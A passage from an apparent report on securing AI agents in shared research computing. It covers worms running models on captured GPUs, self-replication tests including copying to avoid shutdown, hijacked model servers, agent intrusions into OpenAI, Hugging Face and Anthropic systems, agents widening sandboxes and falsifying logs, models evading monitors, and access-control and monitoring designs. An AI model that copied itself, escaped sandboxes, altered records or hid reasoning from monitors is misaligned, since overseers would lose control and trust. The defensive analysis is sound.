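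The evidence also comes disproportionately from careless attackers. Amazon could read the university campaign's records because the operator left the Cairn server open to the internet without a password, and Palo Alto Networks benefited from a similar mistake when the agent exposed its own home directory. Operators who secure their own machines are presumably harder to study and may also be better at breaking into other systems.

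### A worm that runs its model on captured GPUs

Each of these attackers had to supply or rent a model for their agents. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype worm that gets its computing power from the machines it infects. When it captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No company can therefore cut off the worm's access to the model by closing an account. The model then plans further attacks for that copy of the worm and for copies on weaker machines, such as cameras.

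Administrators could stop the Morris worm by fixing the flaws it used, but the Toronto worm examines each machine and works out an attack for it. In the tests, it also exploited three flaws published after its model's training ended, by reading the public warnings about them.

The researchers ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines. On average it gained elevated access to 23.1 of them and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the network. (The paper also puts the share it exploited at 73.8%. That appears to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm identified. As a share of the 33 machines, it is 70%.)

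The worm had a good deal of help from its software and the test setup. Its small model lacked much of the technical knowledge that hacking requires, so the surrounding software supplied it. The researchers also gave every machine a common weakness and placed them all on a flat network, in which each machine can contact every other. Guan and colleagues call this a worst case and say that even basic divisions within the network would substantially limit the spread.

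The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of queries to the model. The researchers had deliberately left out any ability to hide. A separate appraisal, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), calls the experiment stronger evidence for adaptation than for covert operation, and adds that patching, isolating machines and revoking credentials still block the worm's path. Five days is long enough to do all of that if someone is monitoring the network. However, a criminal version would probably hide, and faster hardware will shorten the time available to respond.

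### Systems that copy themselves when told to

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI systems could copy themselves to another machine without having to break into it. Their 2024 paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported success with two models. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) then tested 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They counted an attempt as successful only if the system produced a separate, running copy of itself that could answer requests. The system had to log in to the target machine, transfer the model and its software, install whatever was missing and start everything up. Each system had ten attempts, and 11 of the 32 succeeded.

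As the models grew from 14 billion to 123 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), the success rate rose from one in ten attempts to seven in ten. At a typical two bytes per parameter, the smaller model takes up about 28 gigabytes. Copying that much would stand out on an office network, but researchers on a cluster move larger datasets every day.

| | Toronto worm | Fudan experiments |
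|---|---|---|
| Task | Spread to other machines | Make a working copy of itself |
| Help from the researchers | Attack tools, hacking knowledge and a starting machine | General tools and a target machine it could access |
| Simulated surroundings | 33 machines with planted weaknesses and no internal barriers | Containers on one physical server |
| Result | Copies on 20.4 machines, on average | Working copies from 11 of 32 systems |

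Neither experiment shows that such a system could spread through a well-run network while staff tried to stop it. The Fudan systems did not have to break into anything, and the Toronto worm attacked only machines with weaknesses the researchers had put there. Both were also following instructions, though Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system copied itself without an explicit request after learning, during another task, that people intended to shut it down. The researchers built that scenario to test for this, so it provides little evidence of how often an agent would copy itself during ordinary work.

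All of these models are now old, and Pan and colleagues tested mainly open-weight ones because a copy of a closed model would still depend on its provider's servers. The better open-weight models of late 2026 would very likely copy themselves more reliably. The experiments are most useful to institutions as a warning that an intruder who captures a GPU no longer needs an outside service to run an agent on it.

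### Hijacked AI services

Attackers already use other people's models without building a worm. Many organisations run a model on their own server and leave it open to the internet. Early in 2026, researchers counted 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026). About half could carry out actions as well as write text. Ollama does not require a password by default, so an attacker can use these servers without exploiting a software flaw.

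The security company Symantec set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like one of these open services. In the summer of 2026, an attacker's program connected to it and sent its complete instructions, which were intended for a real model. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026), the hijacked model was to find new targets, break in, steal databases and credentials, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking anybody, which its operators called the "Skynet" mode. The model's owner would pay for the computing, and any provider that noticed the abuse would close the owner's account.

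A day later, a request from another address delivered a mining script. The decoy recorded both requests but ran neither, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* confirms that the attacker's tools were not run. Symantec therefore has good evidence of what the operators wanted but none of how well the operation worked. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the criminals stole data, but that Symantec gives no number of victims. Most of the decoy's more than 127,000 requests came from people or programs searching for open AI services or trying stolen keys, so the total isn't a count of attacks by this agent.

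Attackers have already hijacked AI services and cloud accounts. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that one attacker loaded a hacking agent onto an exposed AI service and used it to attack a French shopping site. The shop's administrators would have traced the attack to the service's owner, who knew nothing about it. The security company Sysdig reports that in November 2025 another intruder found credentials in publicly readable storage, gained administrator rights over the victim's cloud account in under ten minutes, and then ran AI models at the victim's expense. Such stolen access is resold in a market that Infobae says covered more than 30 model providers.

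### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

A company that secures its own systems can still be exposed through software it buys. In October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting office, told Anthropic that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. The agents had used flaws in other companies' sales and administration software. They reached data including meeting transcripts, salary and job offer information, and internal messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

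Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. The agents did not reach its source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed the access the same day.

TechRadar reports that the agents succeeded in hours after Cathedral's human researchers had failed for days. According to Inc. Russia, which draws on The Washington Post, the researchers had spent those days attacking Anthropic's own software and only then turned to the outside tools. The agents may well have been faster, but they also had an easier target, so the two times aren't a fair comparison of people and machines.

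The two companies disagree about the rest. Anthropic invites outsiders to test its systems and pays for what they find, but it accuses Cathedral of hiding the extent of its activity and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral says it followed normal practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. Neither company is neutral, since Cathedral sells this kind of work to governments and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, who is responsible for security at Cognition, read Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He thought Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better, but he described connected third-party applications as a problem for the whole industry.

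Getting in did not require tricking one of Anthropic's agents. The incident is still relevant to any organisation that connects its agents to purchased software, because each connection gives an agent access to a system whose flaws another company has to find and fix. Anthropic switched off the affected services until the suppliers confirmed the repairs. A university department could do the same only if it knew which services its agents were using.

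### How pooling spare machines changes the sums

When institutions pool their spare machines, the chance that at least one machine in the pool has a flaw an intruder could exploit goes up. Suppose that each machine at the three universities has a 1% chance of such a flaw. The chance that at least one machine is vulnerable is then 33% for University C's 40 machines and 89% for all 220 machines together (1 − 0.99²²⁰). This calculation treats flaws as unrelated, but machines at one site often share the same software. Shared software makes it less likely that at least one machine is vulnerable, but when one is, many may be.

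Before the universities pooled their machines, a flaw at C mainly put C at risk. Now, if the agent leaves its all-purpose key on a machine at C, an intruder there can use it to get into A and B, much as the 2020 intruder used stolen SSH keys to move from one supercomputer to the next.

Patching becomes uneven in the same way. Suppose A installs an urgent fix after two days, B after 14, and C after 60 because the server belongs to a department that central IT doesn't know about. A's own machines are safe from the flaw on the third day, but an intruder can still reach A through C and the shared key for another 58 days. A can't shorten that period by patching its own machines faster.

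The GPUs also give attackers a new reason to take over office computers that have nothing interesting on them. Eric Lu priced the RSA-260 computation at about $3.50 per GPU-hour. At that rate, using the 100 GPUs in the example for a 72-hour weekend is worth about $25,000. A thief would make less than that from mining or selling access to a model, but wouldn't pay for the hardware or electricity. An attacker running a worm like Toronto's could also use the GPUs to plan attacks on other institutions.

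Theft of computing power is also easier to miss on a machine that nobody is using. In Condor's day, a workstation's owner might have noticed that it had become slow. Nobody is working at a GPU left idle over a holiday weekend, and staff who have lent it to an agent expect it to be busy.

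## How access is limited

No organisation can find every flaw in its machines or filter out every planted instruction, so the damage depends heavily on how much access it has granted the agent. By late 2026, a careful access grant covered about eight things, from the agent's identity to the date all its access ends. Each prevents a particular kind of trouble but slows the work or takes up somebody's time.

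### A separate account and a short-lived key

A careful institution gives the agent its own account. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of agents, and refusing any agent or key not listed in it. An agent with its own account does not inherit a professor's permissions. Staff can also tell its commands from the professor's and cut off either one's access without affecting the other's.

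Giving agents their own accounts mostly adds administrative work. Somebody has to create each account, decide what it may do, and compare the register of agents with the agents that are running. Many research agents start when a student types a command, and a student who has to wait two days for an agent account will probably run the agent under their own account.

The directorate and its partners also advise replacing long-lived keys with ones that expire when the job ends. A stolen key then stops working even if nobody notices the theft. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) point out in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* that GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, already issues one-hour tokens that work only for named projects.

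Long computations can outlast short-lived keys, as grid users found, so they need a renewal service, which an intruder could break into. A key cancelled early can also keep working for a while, because some systems continue to rely on an approval they gave before the cancellation.

### Quotas, fresh machines and listed addresses

Schedulers can already cap how long a job runs and how many jobs run at once. These quotas stop a runaway agent from filling the cluster and limit how much computing time an intruder can use. They also stop legitimate jobs when someone sets the limit too low. A job that reaches its time limit an hour before finishing has to start again unless it saved a checkpoint.

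Another precaution is to give each session its own isolated machine and wipe it afterwards, so that the next session can't use anything left behind. In 2025, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues tested two proprietary agent products for IBM and managed to run their own commands inside both (*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, 2026). Each product ran in a container, which separates programs on a shared machine only as well as its settings allow. One container could reach cloud storage that held copies of other projects' code. The other had no restrictions on outgoing connections and kept files from one session to the next, so one user could have read another's work.

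Wiping the machine also erases the agent's intermediate results. Zheng and colleagues found that agent processes on the Harvard cluster had a median age of 7.5 days, compared with 3.6 days for people's processes. An agent that loses its machine partway through a task has to reconstruct those results and may repeat actions such as submitting jobs.

Egress control would have blocked ROME's mining traffic before it left the sandbox. But agents constantly need outside code and data, so Zheng and colleagues consider complete isolation impractical. Adding a new source of software means requesting it and waiting for approval. Agents can also get out through an approved address, as OpenAI's agents did through the package service.

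### Reading, writing and asking a person

Separating read access from write access prevents deletions and unwanted changes. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a common kind of access token. The assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, and can use them in every project its user can open. To summarise one project's open issues (reported faults and requests), it needs only two tools, both read-only. A read-only token for that project would be enough, but if the user then wanted the assistant to repair a fault, somebody would have to issue another token. Read-only access also doesn't stop the agent from passing on what it reads.

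Human approval is the usual safeguard for actions that can't be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it wherever a mistake would have serious consequences, such as in system resets, outgoing connections and the deletion of critical records. They add that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Requiring approval would have prevented the PocketOS deletion if the person asked to approve it had read the request.

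People often don't read permission prompts before approving them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may well have been reasonable, but someone who approves nearly every request is likely to stop reading them.

Even an approver who reads carefully may miss a planted instruction. One product that Eykholt and colleagues tested was an agent that repaired reported faults in a code project after the project's owner tagged the report. The testers hid instructions in a report where the agent could read them but the owner's screen did not display them. The product's developers had treated the tag as consent to everything the agent then did. Approval is a better safeguard when it covers one specific action, such as deleting a named volume, than when it covers a whole task. Parkinson and colleagues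 also want the system that issues permissions to write the explanation the approver sees, because a planted instruction may control what the agent says.

### Agents that nobody switched off

A grant of access needs its own end date even if it uses short-lived keys, because a renewal service can keep renewing the keys for years.

In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* reported that Arrakis Security had examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the agents that were still enabled had not run for 60 days but kept their credentials and connections. Outsiders could start about a quarter of these dormant agents through a web address that did not verify who was asking. Of all the agents examined, 19% used keys that never expired.

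Arrakis is a security vendor, so it benefits from alarming figures, and its customers are not a random sample of organisations. The 60-day cut-off also includes agents that are meant to run once a quarter. A quarterly schedule would not explain the 44% that had not run for 180 days. The data come from business software and are weak evidence about research clusters.

Arrakis's chief executive said that nobody removes unused agents because in most companies nobody owns them. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) recommends giving every agent a named owner and an explicit purpose. An end date for an agent's access is more reliable because it works even if the owner has left, but it will also cut off some agents that people still depend on and forgot to renew.

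Excessive access was common long before AI agents. According to research that Parkinson and colleagues cite, accounts in one vendor's study of cloud systems used only 1% of their permissions, and 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more permissions than they needed. Organisations that rarely reduce a fixed program's permissions are unlikely to do better with an agent, whose needs are harder to predict.

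### Why least privilege fits agents badly

Least privilege depends on someone being able to list what a task requires. This is feasible for a phone app because the developer builds it for a fixed purpose and lists the permissions it needs, and anyone can compare that list with the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed purpose or code, only a sentence of instruction from its user.

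In one example, a user asks an agent to post a comment on an issue on a code-hosting site, so the agent needs permission to open that page and write in one box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. The agent has now read a page that may contain planted instructions, so letting it help choose its new permissions is risky. The safe course is to erase what it has read and work out the permissions afresh, but the agent then loses the context that made it useful.

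NIST, the US standards institute, has not yet settled how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask the public for answers in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Even a correct list of permissions can be dangerous, because permissions that are harmless alone can be harmful together. An agent may have good reason to read private files, read text written by strangers, and send messages to outsiders. If it can do all three, a stranger can write text that instructs it to send out the private files. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents that attack. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported case in which an instruction in a public GitHub project led an agent to read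 its user's private projects and publish them. A reviewer who checked that agent's permissions one at a time could have missed the risk.

### Least autonomy

Parisel's theory of least autonomy, published in July 2026, tries to find such combinations even when they are spread over several agents. It starts with a tree of the organisation, with the whole organisation at the top and its divisions, teams and individual files or systems below. The distance between two actions is

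distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both actions, counting the top as 0. F ranges from 1 for ordinary material to 2 for the most sensitive. Two actions in different divisions are therefore far apart, and each extra level they share divides the distance by four.

One agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. The theory counts this as a link when the actions involved are at least a distance θ apart. An agent's effective autonomy is everything it can do itself, plus everything that the agents it can influence, directly or through others, can do. A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

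- No agent's effective autonomy contains two actions farther apart than a limit τ.
- The owner has explicitly allowed every link between agents.
- No group of agents can combine to defeat an approval or to join parts of the organisation that its policy keeps separate.

An approval can fail the third condition without anyone intending it. If one agent requests access and another approves it, the requester may be able to write the evidence the approver reads.

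Under the theory, if the three universities form one tree with a campus on each branch, any two actions on different campuses are at least 0.5 (2⁻¹) apart. Two laboratories on one campus are between 0.125 and 0.25 apart. With τ at 0.4, no agent could work on two campuses. Using a separate agent on each campus would not help if a fourth agent, with its own folder at A, coordinated them by message. At any θ up to 0.5, what they can do at B and C would count as part of the fourth agent's autonomy. To allow such work, the universities would have to raise τ to 0.5 or more and record that they accept one agent spanning all three campuses. Somebody ought to make that decision deliberately, but at present a researcher can make it by installing a program.

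Parisel illustrates the theory with an invented company and reports no measurements. Its results depend on θ and τ, which security staff have to choose. Parisel acknowledges that the distance also does not account for what an action does. Reading a folder and emptying it are at distance zero from each other because both involve the same folder, so the theory would not flag an agent that can delete a doctoral student's only copy of their measurements. The theory is meant to supplement least privilege and cannot replace it.

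### Elastic least privilege

In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues proposed letting an agent's permissions grow when a task needs it and shrink again afterwards. The agent always holds a small baseline of permissions. It can borrow more within an envelope that its owner has set, and each loan is a lease that ends by itself. A ceiling forbids certain combinations outright, including the trifecta. Borrowing uses up a budget that refills over time, at a rate per minute of

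cost = s × the sum, over all borrowed permissions, of (h × w)

Here w is the power of a permission, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor s equals 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has, so s rises from 1.5 with one of the trifecta's three parts to 3 with two. The system always refuses the third part. The factor h starts at 1, rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time, and falls back later.

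Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that repairs a faulty program. The agent spends 1.5 units a minute to read the code and 12 to read and write it. If it reads for six minutes to find the fault and then gets write access for another six, it spends 93 units. Requesting both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. The agent sees these rates before it acts, so it can choose the plan that uses fewer units.

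In a later task, a planted instruction makes the agent collect its user's private projects, one a minute. The charge against the agent's budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, and the remaining budget does not cover the ninth project. The owner receives a single strange request covering 22 projects instead of 22 separate prompts. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight projects it had borrowed. The agent also tries twice to publish what it read. The ceiling blocks both attempts, even after the agent has lost access to the projects, because their contents may still be in its context.

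All these figures come from a short simulation whose settings Parkinson and colleagues chose to make the mechanism visible. They report no measured results and leave open whether models would respond to the prices. They cite an earlier test of 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models chose a needlessly powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

The system enforces some of the protections (the ceiling, leases and budget) whether or not the agent cooperates. This works only if every route the agent can use passes through that system. On an ordinary cluster, an agent could bypass it with a password found in somebody's readable script. The budget also limits only how long an agent holds access, not what it does in that time, and an agent can copy a private project in seconds.

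The ceiling stopped the leak in the simulated attack. A site could adopt a ceiling without the prices, which would be much simpler. The ceiling would also block some honest work, such as moving private code to a public project, until the owner made an exception. Short leases suit quick repairs better than long simulations. With the example's settings, a write lease lasts at most 20 minutes, so an agent that saves results throughout a 24-hour run would need 72 leases. Its owner would do better to put the results folder in the baseline.

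### Where to put the limit

The same rule can be worth a lot or very little, depending on what enforces it.

| Where the limit is | What it can control | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Anything that words can describe | The agent misreads it, reasons its way around it or obeys a planted instruction instead |
| The agent's own software | Each command or tool call before it runs | A permitted command has a forbidden effect, or the agent changes the settings |
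| The operating system or scheduler | Files, programs, memory, hours and queues | The agent misuses something it may use, or the system has a flaw |
| The network | Which addresses the agent contacts and, in some designs, what it sends | The damage stays on the machine, or the agent tells a permitted address too much |

Fokou (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argues against relying on the prompt because a model processes its safety instructions and an attacker's text in the same way, so whatever misleads the model also disables the instructions. Fokou built a system in which the model can only propose actions, and a separate program that the model cannot alter checks them and carries them out. The test assumed that an attacker already controlled the model, and Fokou sent 280 harmful actions straight to the checking program. In its default setting, the program blocked all but three (98.9%) and wrongly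 blocked nothing. This is a sensible test because the result does not depend on how well a particular model resists persuasion. However, Fokou designed both the defence and the test, and other attackers may try actions that the test did not include.

An agent's own software often limits it to a list of permitted commands. In one product that Eykholt and colleagues tested, the developers had allowed only listed commands and banned the dangerous options they knew of, but the testers found listed commands with lesser-known features that could run anything.

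Zheng and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the Harvard records. They want checks beneath the agent because agents tend to work around restrictions, as some did by widening their own sandboxes. A filter that reads commands could catch some mistakes early, but a script can do the same thing as a forbidden command, so they also want the operating system to restrict which files and system functions a program can use, however it tries to reach them. They have not solved false alarms, and a limit that keeps blocking legitimate science will not stay in place for long on a research cluster.

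In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) propose enforcing access limits in the network. Their design pairs each agent with a separate program, called a sidecar, that intercepts its messages and requests. The sidecar can let a request through, remove part of it, refuse it or ask a person. It gets its rules from a central server that the agent cannot change. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, and a second component evaluates those that depend on context, such as whether a medical detail that belongs in a health application should go to a restaurant-booking service.

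Tran and colleagues base their case on a well-known 1984 argument about network design, which holds that a function belongs at the ends of a network when only the ends can perform it completely. An agent that somebody can manipulate cannot reliably block its own leaks, so they conclude that the network should block them.

This is a good argument for taking the job away from the agent, but a weaker one for giving it to the network, because the operating system is also outside the agent and can prevent damage that never leaves the machine. If an agent emptied an old folder at B, a network rule about outside addresses would not detect it. Tran and colleagues also route file access through the sidecar, but then the sidecar is doing the operating system's work.

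Their design has no test results yet, and they list several weaknesses. An attacker may feed false context to the component that judges requests. The sidecar cannot control data after it leaves the organisation. It checks what an agent sends, but checking what arrives is much harder because the sender can hide or fake the information the check needs. This matters to linked universities because university B must handle requests from an agent whose sidecar, if it has one, belongs to university A.

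A site can combine all four. The scheduler is the natural place to set quotas, the operating system to limit folders, and the network to limit addresses. The prompt is useful for requests that the other three can't express, such as asking the agent to report a missing file instead of looking for another copy, but a site should assume that the agent will sometimes ignore the prompt.

### Official guidance and what it binds

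In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advised organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. Taken literally, this advice would rule out running an agent under an ordinary research account that can open a whole group's unpublished data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of the advice for individuals in August, after an incident involving an agent.

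NIST is at an earlier stage. The draft paper by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions, including how to identify agents, delegate a person's authority to them and cancel their keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST still plans a demonstration project and, eventually, a practice guide with worked examples. NIST has left agents from untrusted outside sources for later, so the guide may not help University B much in deciding how to treat an agent from elsewhere.

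OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of common software risks, published a list of the top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 security researchers. Fokou describes the list's central principle as "least agency", meaning that an agent should have to earn autonomy, within bounds, rather than get it by default. The list covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and rogue agents. It is most useful as a checklist for system designers.

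Microsoft's July guidance is more like a set of instructions for administrators. It recommends a dedicated identity with a named owner, roles limited to the resources and data the task needs, controls that restrict the agent to approved tools, and records of what the agent did.

None of these four documents is binding. The agencies present their guide as general material and disclaim liability, NIST's document is a draft, OWASP's is a list of risks, and Microsoft's is a vendor's recommendation. Researchers do have to follow each site's rules, such as the University of Arizona's ban on submitting jobs without explicit approval. A university could make parts of the guidance binding by adding them to its own terms of use, but each of the three universities would have to do this separately.

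### A grant for the three universities

A scoped grant for the holiday-weekend simulation might look like this. The simulation needs 2,400 GPU-hours, of which A would supply 480 and B and C 960 each. The quotas add a quarter for jobs that fail. (All the figures are again invented.)

| Term | What the three universities agree |
|---|---|
| Identity | A new account for this agent at each site, with the research group's leader as owner and a named contact at B and C |
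| Credentials | A different key for each site, valid for 12 hours, which the site renews only while the simulation has work there |
| Computing | At most 600 GPU-hours at A, 1,200 at B and 1,200 at C, in jobs of up to four hours that give way to local users |
| Machine | A new virtual machine at A for the agent, wiped afterwards, with no direct logins to compute nodes |
| Addresses | The model provider, the three clusters and a package store that the agent can read but not write to |
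| Reading | One folder at each site with the simulation's code and inputs |
| Writing | One new results folder at each site, which the site copies every six hours to a place the agent cannot change |
| Approval | The owner approves any deletion of results; the local contact approves any extra folder, address or computing time |
| End | 9 a.m. on Tuesday, with no job allowed to run past it |

The schedulers would enforce the quotas and end every job at its time limit, the operating systems would control which folders the AI system can open, and the networks would control which addresses it can reach. The time limit applies to jobs as well as keys because a queued job can run after the key used to submit it has expired.

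This grant would have prevented most of the problems described in the first section. The agent could not have opened the transfer script at B or emptied the student's folder. A thief who took over the accounts could have used at most 3,000 GPU-hours, worth about $10,500 at Eric Lu's price of $3.50 per GPU-hour, compared with about $25,000 for the whole weekend.

But suppose the calibration file at C is missing again and C's share of the work never starts. The agent correctly reports this and waits. The 60 GPUs at A and B could finish everything in 40 hours (2,400 ÷ 60), well before Tuesday. But their quotas run out after 30 hours, with 1,800 GPU-hours of the simulation done, and the rest has to wait until somebody at a university answers a message on a holiday weekend. Quotas of 800 GPU-hours at A and 1,600 at B would have avoided the delay, but they would also have increased the amount a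 thief could use by 600 GPU-hours.

The three keys are also stored on one machine at A, so an intruder on that machine gets all three accounts, even though each key works at only one site. Running a separate agent at each university would keep the keys apart, but the agents would then need a way to exchange messages, and someone would have to restrict that too.

Data can still leak, because the agent has to send some of what it reads to the model provider. The inputs must therefore be data that all three universities are willing to share with that company. The grant limits what the accounts may do, but it doesn't protect against software flaws like those that every professional in the ARTEMIS study found using a student account.

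Finally, an agent that keeps to every term can still get the science wrong. If a job keeps failing, the agent might choose a bad setting that lets it finish normally but with a wrong answer. The group could use its spare computing time to repeat 5% of the pieces at a different site, which would take 120 GPU-hours. This would reveal a fault in one site's machines, but not a bad setting that the agent had used everywhere.

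## How agents are watched, stopped and answered for

A grant like this limits what an agent can do, but somebody still has to notice when a limit fails. In the main incidents from 2024 to 2026, noticing the failure sometimes took months.

| Incident | Who noticed first | What gave it away | How long it took | Notice to the affected party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, 2024 | Its developers | Processes that kept multiplying | Not published | Nobody outside was affected |
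| ROME, 2025 | Alibaba Cloud | Firewall alerts about the training servers | Not published | The training team's own company was affected |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Several security signals taken together | Under 58 hours | OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, nine days after they got in |
| OpenAI's research cluster, July 2026 | OpenAI | Unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | The same day | OpenAI itself was affected |
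| Anthropic's first three reported incidents, from April 2026 | Anthropic | Old transcripts | About three months for the earliest | 27 July, to the two organisations it could reach |
| Australia's Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | OpenAI | A later review | 10 to 14 weeks, counted to the notice | 10 September |

In three of the six cases, the first signal came from network or security logs. In two of those three, someone outside the team running the agents saw it first. In the last two cases, nobody noticed at the time.

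OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face case was awkward. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. Two days later, an alert on OpenAI's own network led its staff to a store of stolen credentials, including some for Hugging Face. When OpenAI warned Hugging Face, it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because the attacker had used them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights this detail.

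The victims did not reliably detect the intrusions either. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The Australian government's systems also missed the Medicare intrusion, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia says OpenAI agent breached Medicare health data portal*, and the prime minister complained about how long OpenAI took to report it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) suggests that Hugging Face was unusually well placed to detect an intrusion because it is an AI company that uses AI in its defences.

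Anthropic had the evidence in its records from April but did not look for it until OpenAI's disclosure in July. It found suspicious transcripts on the first day of searching and had found all three incidents by the next day.

### What monitoring needs

Staff first need to know which agent did what. Many of OpenAI's sandboxes used the same credential for the package service, so the credential alone could not identify the agent behind a request. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new work in July. Separate accounts for agents, which the previous section recommended for limiting access, also make it much easier to trace actions to a particular agent.

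The agent must also be unable to change the record. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in some of the transcripts they read, whereas OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors used. Both can be true if a company keeps more than one record. A cluster can get an independent record from its scheduler, file servers and network equipment, provided that the agent's account cannot change any of them. The monitoring system needs the same protection. Axios reported that agents that got into OpenAI's research cluster read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

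Alerts on network traffic have the best record so far. They exposed ROME's mining, and one on 27 June drew OpenAI's attention to agents that were scanning its research network. Alerts on computing time could catch other problems, especially if they compare the time used with the work done. Suppose that by Sunday noon the three universities' agent has used 1,500 GPU-hours, but the finished and running pieces of the simulation account for only 1,100. The group allowed a quarter extra for failed jobs, which brings the total to 1,375 and leaves 125 GPU-hours unexplained. A plain quota would not take effect until the agent had used all 3,000. Neither the comparison nor the quota would catch an agent copying a private file, which takes almost no computing time.

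Somebody also has to connect the signals from different security tools. Several of Hugging Face's tools raised signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. This is the technology company noze's summary of Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Hugging Face's first statement had said that a language model that sorts security signals connected them. Both accounts can be true if the model did so late. Rob Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, says in an article for the training organisation SANS that each early probe was too minor on its own to trigger an escalation.

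By noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the roughly 17,600 recorded actions fell on a Saturday and Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. A university that lends its GPUs over a holiday weekend would need the same arrangement, even though it has the fewest people available to respond then.

Connecting signals is harder across institutions. Suppose that A, B and C each alert their staff when an account is refused ten times in an hour, and the agent is refused seven times at each site. No site raises an alarm, although the agent has been refused 21 times and is plainly trying to get at something. To see this, the sites would have to share their logs promptly and know that the three accounts belong to one agent. After the Stakkato intrusions, TeraGrid's staff built a page for matching people's accounts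 across sites, and agents need something similar. Shared logs also reveal what researchers are working on, so the universities would have to agree on which entries to share.

Information can also fail to reach the right people within one company. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* reports that OpenAI's staff failed for weeks to notice that agents were exchanging messages. OpenAI later said that an internal team saw some of the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, about two weeks after the first message. But the people in charge of the response on 5 July did not understand what the messages meant. The company therefore had this important information for more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face, but it had not reached the people who could have acted on it.

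### How reliable the monitors are

A monitor can read both an agent's actions and its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. OpenAI already monitored most of its internal coding agents this way, but not the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke in.

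That would have been early enough to prevent the attack. This is plausible, since many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied, and had tuned its monitoring during the review to find this kind of behaviour. A monitor is likely to do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before.

Monitoring a model's visible reasoning may also be getting less effective. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. In tests where the institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models got past a monitor that could see only their actions more often than earlier ones did. Because the models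 were told to escape, the tests measure ability, not inclination. The institute concludes that no other method can yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

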